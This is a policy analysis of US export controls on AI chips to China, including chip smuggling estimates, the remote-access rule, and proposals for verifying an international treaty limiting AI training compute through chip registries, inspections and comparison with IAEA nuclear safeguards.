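In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff.

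The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's. The threshold still determines which chips need a licence, but exceeding it no longer means BIS will probably refuse one. Washington has never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

China also restricted imports. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but that the companies held back after guidance from their own government. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in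 Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

### Smuggling cases

Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to an official statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case, they accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer of conspiring to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. No court has established the allegations, and the company is not a defendant (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, 2026). A consultant to the company has pleaded guilty (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US*). Prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth of the servers reached China, although they also say most of the orders went there.

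In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, claiming he had smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation, but the US government has announced no charges. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia recorded the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Measurement error can explain a discrepancy in plutonium, but it cannot explain this gap of about 50,000 because chips can be counted individually. The remaining chips might be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not record.

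The Straits Times article *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* cites people familiar with these investigations who said Nvidia is a witness, not a target. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

Smuggling seems to have grown as lawful substitutes disappeared. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a US House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when BIS restricted the H800. His industry sources said large operations were running by early 2024. The Financial Times later reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July 2025, a period when the H20 also needed a licence. A tighter limit can therefore reduce lawful sales by more than it reduces the buyer's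 supply.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre, simulated smuggling through small resellers and cloud companies acting as fronts. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI built its own model.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
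|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as given by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. One calculation starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were on their way to China, the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. It subtracts an allowance for false reports and failed deliveries, then adds one for undetected smuggling. The model assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of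 80 percent and 1 million at 10 percent.

The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles, giving a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Averaging the two narrows the range, perhaps too much, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and prosecutors have not proved either case at trial.

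Customs records provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with smuggling, but countries also record goods in transit differently. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes.

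The evidence makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but the total is uncertain. In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and three times the processing power of the H20s China had lawfully imported by April 2025. At the top of the estimated range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

BIS has few resources to improve on these estimates. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget in just three reported cases. CNAS's recommendations include more funding for the bureau, rewards for informants and software that lets owners prove where their chips are.

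### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent time on restricted chips in another country. Export rules apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad, but a data centre's customer receives none of these. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

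The October 2023 rule prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether this covered rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent.

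Members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS clear authority over rented computing, but it has not become law. BIS still issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work are counted together towards this threshold.

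The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. A customer running slightly fewer at half their peak speed would take about ten months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore allows a modest training run but not a frontier one.

The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later uses them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless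 the supplier resolves the doubt. This puts the burden on the party with the information, as paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement does for states.

The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems if the supplier reports it. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

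The legality of earlier rentals is disputed. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presents the rule as protecting "existing restrictions". BIS now maintains that since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited violators to report themselves. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule. A company that relied on that advice to rent computing power openly has a much better defence than one that hid a shipment.

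### What the limits cost Chinese developers

The controls have made chips more expensive and harder to get. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI describes, about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, though the manufacturer's price for them was roughly $50 million in total. Chinese alternatives were scarce. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. CNAS found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable Chinese models. But CNAS also cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which does not suggest a severe shortage at the time.

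Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow connections by overlapping data transfers with calculation and limiting how many servers each token's data was sent to.

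V3 is good evidence that the 2022 connection limit was a weak barrier, but much weaker evidence about the effect of limiting processing power, because the H800 matched the H100's speed for AI work. The $5.6 million covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments or the purchase of the chips. One efficient model also doesn't show what the company could have done with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

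Nvidia argues that the limits harm American industry by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang has said China's AI chip market could be worth about $50 billion in the coming years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, warned that Chinese rivals could disrupt the global industry in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. The Trump administration accepted part of this argument. Officials hoped H200 sales would slow China's push for its own chips while the newest American designs remained unavailable to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

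Nvidia has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Export limits do give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. But the Chinese government held back H20 and H200 imports even after Washington allowed them, which suggests that it wants a domestic industry whatever the United States is willing to sell. American restrictions may have strengthened that policy.

### Choosing what to measure

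Nvidia reduced its chips' connection speed to comply with the 2022 rule and their processing power to comply with the 2023 rule, each time keeping the capabilities its customers valued more. Officials closed each gap only after a chip designed to fit it had been on sale for some time. Chemists who look for a toxic compound outside the official schedules exploit the same kind of weakness, but Nvidia's designs were lawful.

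Requiring a licence for any chip that reaches either limit would have covered the H800 from the start, but also a wider range of ordinary products. The 2023 limit applied to the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. BIS can also tell a company that a particular product needs a licence. This lets it act without rewriting the limit but leaves companies less certain about what they may sell.

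Limiting one measurable property gives companies a reason to design products that reduce only that property. Before publishing a limit, drafters should therefore work out the best product possible just below it and decide whether they would accept its sale in large numbers.

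## Checking declared computing power and looking for hidden clusters

American officials enforce their chip limits alone, and China has never promised to help them. If the two governments agreed to limit AI development itself, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors would then check the computing sites that a state had declared and search for any it had left out, as the IAEA does with nuclear sites.

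No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article. The researchers work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. They describe superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The draft is still useful to readers who reject its purpose, because its limits and procedures are exact enough for anyone to work out whether inspectors could enforce them.

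### The limits in the draft

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | Over 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding a cluster | Over 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or over 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Registered, and kept at a declared site |

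The ban begins at a tenth of the computing power at which a developer must notify the European Commission. It would have stopped many models that companies have already released, but the draft allows people to keep using them. A technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the training limits. They assume an H100 runs at half its peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the European Commission's example. Sixteen H100s would then need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one.

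Each state would have 120 days to register its clusters and report the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would have to show the technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then each have to approve the run in writing. The IAEA has no comparable power because it inspects reactors but does not license them.

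### Counting the chips at a declared site

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s in one data centre. Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the register and check the racks for those chips. The sampling formula used for plutonium containers also works here. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing, and how long the missing chips would take to complete a banned training run.

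| Chips missing | Chips to check | Time the missing chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | 12 days |
| 130 | About 2,300 | 90 days |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 117 days |
| 17 | About 16,200 | Almost 2 years |

A sample of 300 chips is small for a site this size and would have only a 26 percent chance of revealing that 100 were missing. Whether that matters depends on how soon the inspectors return. The IAEA sets its significant quantity and its timeliness goals separately, but for chips the two depend on each other because the banned amount is computing speed multiplied by time. If inspectors came only when the register was updated, every 90 days, about 130 missing chips could finish a banned run between visits. Inspectors would therefore need to check about 2,300 chips each time or come more often.

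Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where some of the material ends up as dust in glove boxes. But chips break, and an owner could claim that working ones had failed and send them elsewhere. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 failures a day, though a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is lost. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction.

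### What the chips are computing

A complete set of serial numbers shows that the chips are on site, but not how they have been used. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, and they look no different afterwards. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so even daily inspections could miss the whole training run.

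The draft therefore calls for continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors and cameras would watch the equipment, and sensors would record its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare each job, and the technical body could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. Owners would have to switch off chips if nobody could verify what they were doing, which gives companies a reason to help the inspectors.

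Slower connections between chips could make inspectors' work easier. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore run models for customers but could hardly train a large one. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this barrier, so inspectors could not rely on it permanently.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how sensors and rerunning declared jobs could support each other. The operator declares which models, data and code it used. Computers trusted by both sides repeat parts of the declared work and compare the results. Sensors outside the chips estimate all the computing done at the site, and the declared jobs should add up to that total. If they add up to less, some of the work is missing from the declaration.

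This method applies material balance accounting to computation, and at a large site it has the same weakness as the balance at a plutonium plant. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the estimate is uncertain by 1 percent, inspectors cannot account for 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two and a half times the banned amount. A daily balance would be much better at detecting an abrupt violation, because 1 percent of a day's computing is less than a tenth of a banned run, but it would do little to detect a violation spread over many days.

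The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. Baker and colleagues list the link between a job and its expected electricity use as an unsolved research problem, so nobody can yet say how large the error would be. As at a plutonium plant, inspectors would need evidence besides the balance, such as the repeated jobs and checks of the code.

Companies would also resist showing foreign inspectors their models and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a data centre that both governments have examined and trust. It would run agreed checks on confidential records without exposing the records. The difficulty is building a facility in which neither government can hide a way of copying the other's secrets.

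Military and intelligence data centres are even harder to check. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it resembles the submarine exemption in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would have the least access at the sites where a government could most easily keep a project secret.

### Which methods exist today

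Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They argue that each, if fully developed, could establish compliance on its own, so an agreement could survive if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it would work | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some versions are common, but secure ones need more research and perhaps new chips |
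| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Inspectors estimate total computing and repeat some of the declared jobs | Engineers could add sensors to existing sites, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use |
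| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Ready to use, though skilled liars may pass |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The three methods that governments could use now all depend on people, and nobody can calculate how likely they are to work. The six methods are also not fully independent of one another. For example, a government could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by staffing a secret project with a few loyal people.

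The six layers are also designed to detect violations larger than the smallest ones the draft bans. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the draft's assumed speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the draft's limit. A system designed for that scale might miss a smaller training run that Scher and colleagues would forbid.

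Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They base this on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across several sites, which would force inspectors to watch small data centres as well as large ones. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work, because weapons move and armies will not let rivals study them.

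Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors inside the data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already argued that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

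This is plausible as engineering, but the difficulty becomes political. According to the commentary on the draft, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Those inspectors work for the American government. Under the draft, Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres that hold some of the country's most valuable trade secrets, and American inspectors would do the same in China.

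### Following chips from the factory

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) groups methods of detecting violations by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Some need its permission, some need special rules for hardware, and others, such as satellite images, need little or no cooperation. A search for undeclared clusters would combine all three kinds, with the hardware rules starting where chips are made.

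Few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Two or three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to its registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

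Taiwan's disputed status would complicate monitoring of its chip factories, but there is a precedent. Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though it is not a party to the NPT. China's growing chip industry may be harder to monitor, because the Chinese government would control the factories and have a reason to conceal some of their output.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips already sold. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the registers, much as the IAEA compared the past output of South Africa's enrichment plants with its declared uranium. The difference would include broken chips, bookkeeping errors, hidden chips and smuggled chips. The smuggled chips probably number in the hundreds of thousands, and China could not easily declare them without confirming where they came from. An amnesty for smuggled chips might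 therefore produce a more accurate register than a threat of punishment would.

### Searching by electricity, satellite and informants

An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A large data centre therefore needs heavy transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can detect both. The table combines this figure with Scher and colleagues' judgement of which methods would help one state check another.

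| Chips in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Electricity data | Sales records and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No help | Very useful |
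| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | No help | No help | Very useful |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | No help | No help | Very useful |

These ratings are estimates, and nobody has tested them in a real search. Even where satellites work well, they show that a building has a large power supply but not what is inside. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit them all to check that none contains a data centre.

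Small clusters are hard to find, but they also work slowly, so the draft's timetable allows more time to register them. The draft projects that states will register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. In most cases that is just before the cluster could finish a banned training run. It projects that states will reach the 16-chip clusters only in the second year, which contradicts Article V's requirement that they register everything within 120 days. If the treaty kept that deadline, many states would be in breach on day 121 because they had not yet found every small cluster, and their honest delays would look the same as deliberate concealment.

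Sales records and informants therefore offer the best chance of finding clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips. The draft would protect people who report a violation, along with their families. It would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak and oblige states to offer them asylum. Nuclear treaties contain no such protection. Scher and colleagues also expect some staff to come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves.

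Rahman, a colleague of theirs at MIRI, is less hopeful. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against a state, because a programme in one country cannot easily reach people in another government's secret project. Experience with earlier treaties gives both views some support. Vil Mirzayanov, Vladimir Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel all exposed secret weapons work by their own governments. But Pasechnik defected well over a decade after the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, and AI developers would need far less time than that.

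Payment might bring people forward sooner. Rahman cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. The US Senate has passed a bill to extend this model to violations of the chip export rules. The draft leaves payment out because a government might regard it as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

### Remedies for training split across small clusters

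Rahman finds from simulations that a determined developer could split a banned training run among unregistered clusters, though at a higher cost than on a single site. The draft's definition of a cluster already includes chips in different places if they are networked to work together. Such an arrangement would therefore be illegal, but it would be difficult to detect.

One of Rahman's remedies is to count memory as well as speed. If the limit covers only speed, a cluster of older, slower chips can stay under it while holding far more memory than 16 H100s do, and memory determines how large a model the cluster can train efficiently. He proposed that states also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total in 16 H100s. The current draft includes that limit.

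He estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would remain exempt, as would a standard server with eight H100s. A similar gap in the export rules allowed Nvidia to export the H20, and someone may still find a third property that this rule does not cover.

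Rahman rates the remedies separately against private groups and against states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
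| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four and rejects the other two. Restricting everyone's internet connection to stop a few developers would be out of proportion, and most traffic is encrypted anyway.

A registry would work better if the authorities could verify where chips are. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may have caused the delay. If many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would at least know that something was wrong. In another proposal, a chip would work only while it held a temporary licence that the authorities had to renew.

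Neither feature is in use on current chips, and engineers can add them only to chips that already have suitable built-in software. Millions of existing chips would therefore stay outside such a system until they wore out. For some years, the registry would depend mostly on paperwork and visits.

The other measures become more useful as a developer spreads its chips more widely. More sites require more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might disclose what they know. The purchases would also cost millions of dollars, and investigators could trace them the way banks trace money laundering. If inspectors found one site, its records might lead them to others, so Rahman advises them to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

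### Who can block an inspection

When a registry, satellite or informant points to a hidden site, someone has to inspect it. Under the draft, any party may request a challenge inspection, and once the request is approved, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours, which would be more than enough time to empty a small computer room.

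The draft also permits up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. This could solve a problem with the chemical treaty, under which no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. If inspections happened every few weeks, a request would no longer amount to a grave public accusation. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia conducted on each other's territory under an agreed quota of 18 a year.

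The approval procedure undermines all this. An Executive Council must agree to each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own data centres, so challenge inspections under the current draft would mainly apply to countries other than these two, which have the most AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

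If a state blocked inspectors, the others could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let them sabotage or bomb a data centre on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and it calls on the other parties not to retaliate. The paper argues that a clear threat would deter violations. It also recommends concentrating chips at declared sites, partly because other states could then disable them more easily.

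Iran refuses to tell the IAEA where its uranium is partly because it fears that the information would help someone choose targets. Under the draft, helping to choose targets would be one of the chip register's stated purposes. A government that took the threat seriously would have a strong reason to leave some chips off the register, even if it had no plan to train a banned model with them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

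Politicians and AI executives often propose an "IAEA for AI". In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined whether each of 24 IAEA tools has an equivalent for AI, setting aside whether to create such an agency. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

Krawec considers a database of public information the most feasible tool. The IAEA has one that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check each entry by hand. Independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI without any government's consent. She ranks voluntary reporting second. States already use it to tell the IAEA about trade in uranium ore concentrate that the ordinary rules don't cover, and AI companies already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks. She rates the third tool, a full inventory of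 the hardware at each data centre, low because it would require an international body with the power to demand it.

Krawec ranks the tools by how soon they could be introduced. Ranking them by how much they would reveal about a state that wanted to hide something would probably produce a different order. For example, sampling 100,000 chips is impossible without the inventory. Public information can still direct inspectors to a contradiction, and Krawec stresses that the IAEA's strength lies in comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and information published by others.

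The physical differences between nuclear material and AI help inspectors in some respects and hinder them in others.

| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Many countries can mine uranium | A few companies make advanced chips |
| Counting | Liquids and powders leave measurement errors | Inspectors can count chips exactly |
| Signs of past use | Particles can remain for years | A chip shows no trace of an old training run |
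| Copying | Nobody can copy plutonium | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model |
| Ageing | Plutonium stays usable for decades | Chips are typically replaced within a few years |
| Amount needed | A given bomb design always needs the same amount | Better methods reduce the compute needed |

The lack of traces is probably the most serious weakness, because it means AI monitoring must be continuous. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes reconstruct part of the past from physical evidence, as they did with North Korea's plutonium. But inspectors who arrive a month after an illegal training run would need records made at the time, or people who remember it.

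Late discovery is worse when the hidden item can be copied. The IAEA can seal and count hidden uranium once it finds it, but inspectors who find a banned model cannot establish how many copies have already been moved elsewhere. The draft accepts this for models that companies have released publicly, and tries only to prevent anyone from improving them much.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the objection further by pointing out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, whereas judging what an AI system can do may require an inspector as capable as the system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can check physical measurements against an objective standard but have no accepted method for detecting a model's harmful effects in advance.

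These are good arguments against a treaty that limits what AI systems can do. They are weaker against one that limits chips and training compute, which is why Harack and colleagues concentrate on hardware. But training compute is only a proxy for what AI systems can do, and Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training to keep that proxy accurate for longer. Inspectors would then also have to monitor people, by tracking researchers' employment and placing auditors in some organisations. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, which is a manageable number. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could come up with a useful idea.

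Nuclear and chemical inspectors already visit commercial plants, so private ownership and civilian use are less of an obstacle to inspection than they seem. AI chips have a wider range of customers, though, and a mistaken order to switch off a data centre could interrupt services for millions of people within minutes.

Ansari notes that a new agency, like the IAEA, could not enforce its own findings. Governments may also be less willing to pay for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observed that they gave AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons, but suggested that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

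### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they are far from agreeing to checks of this kind. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

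Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other every year, in confidence, where their data centres are and how much capacity they have, and give notice of large training runs. Only in the third stage would they negotiate a training limit and test ways to verify it. Exchanging data centre locations would be a useful early test, because each side could compare the other's list with its own satellite images before anyone had agreed to admit an inspector.
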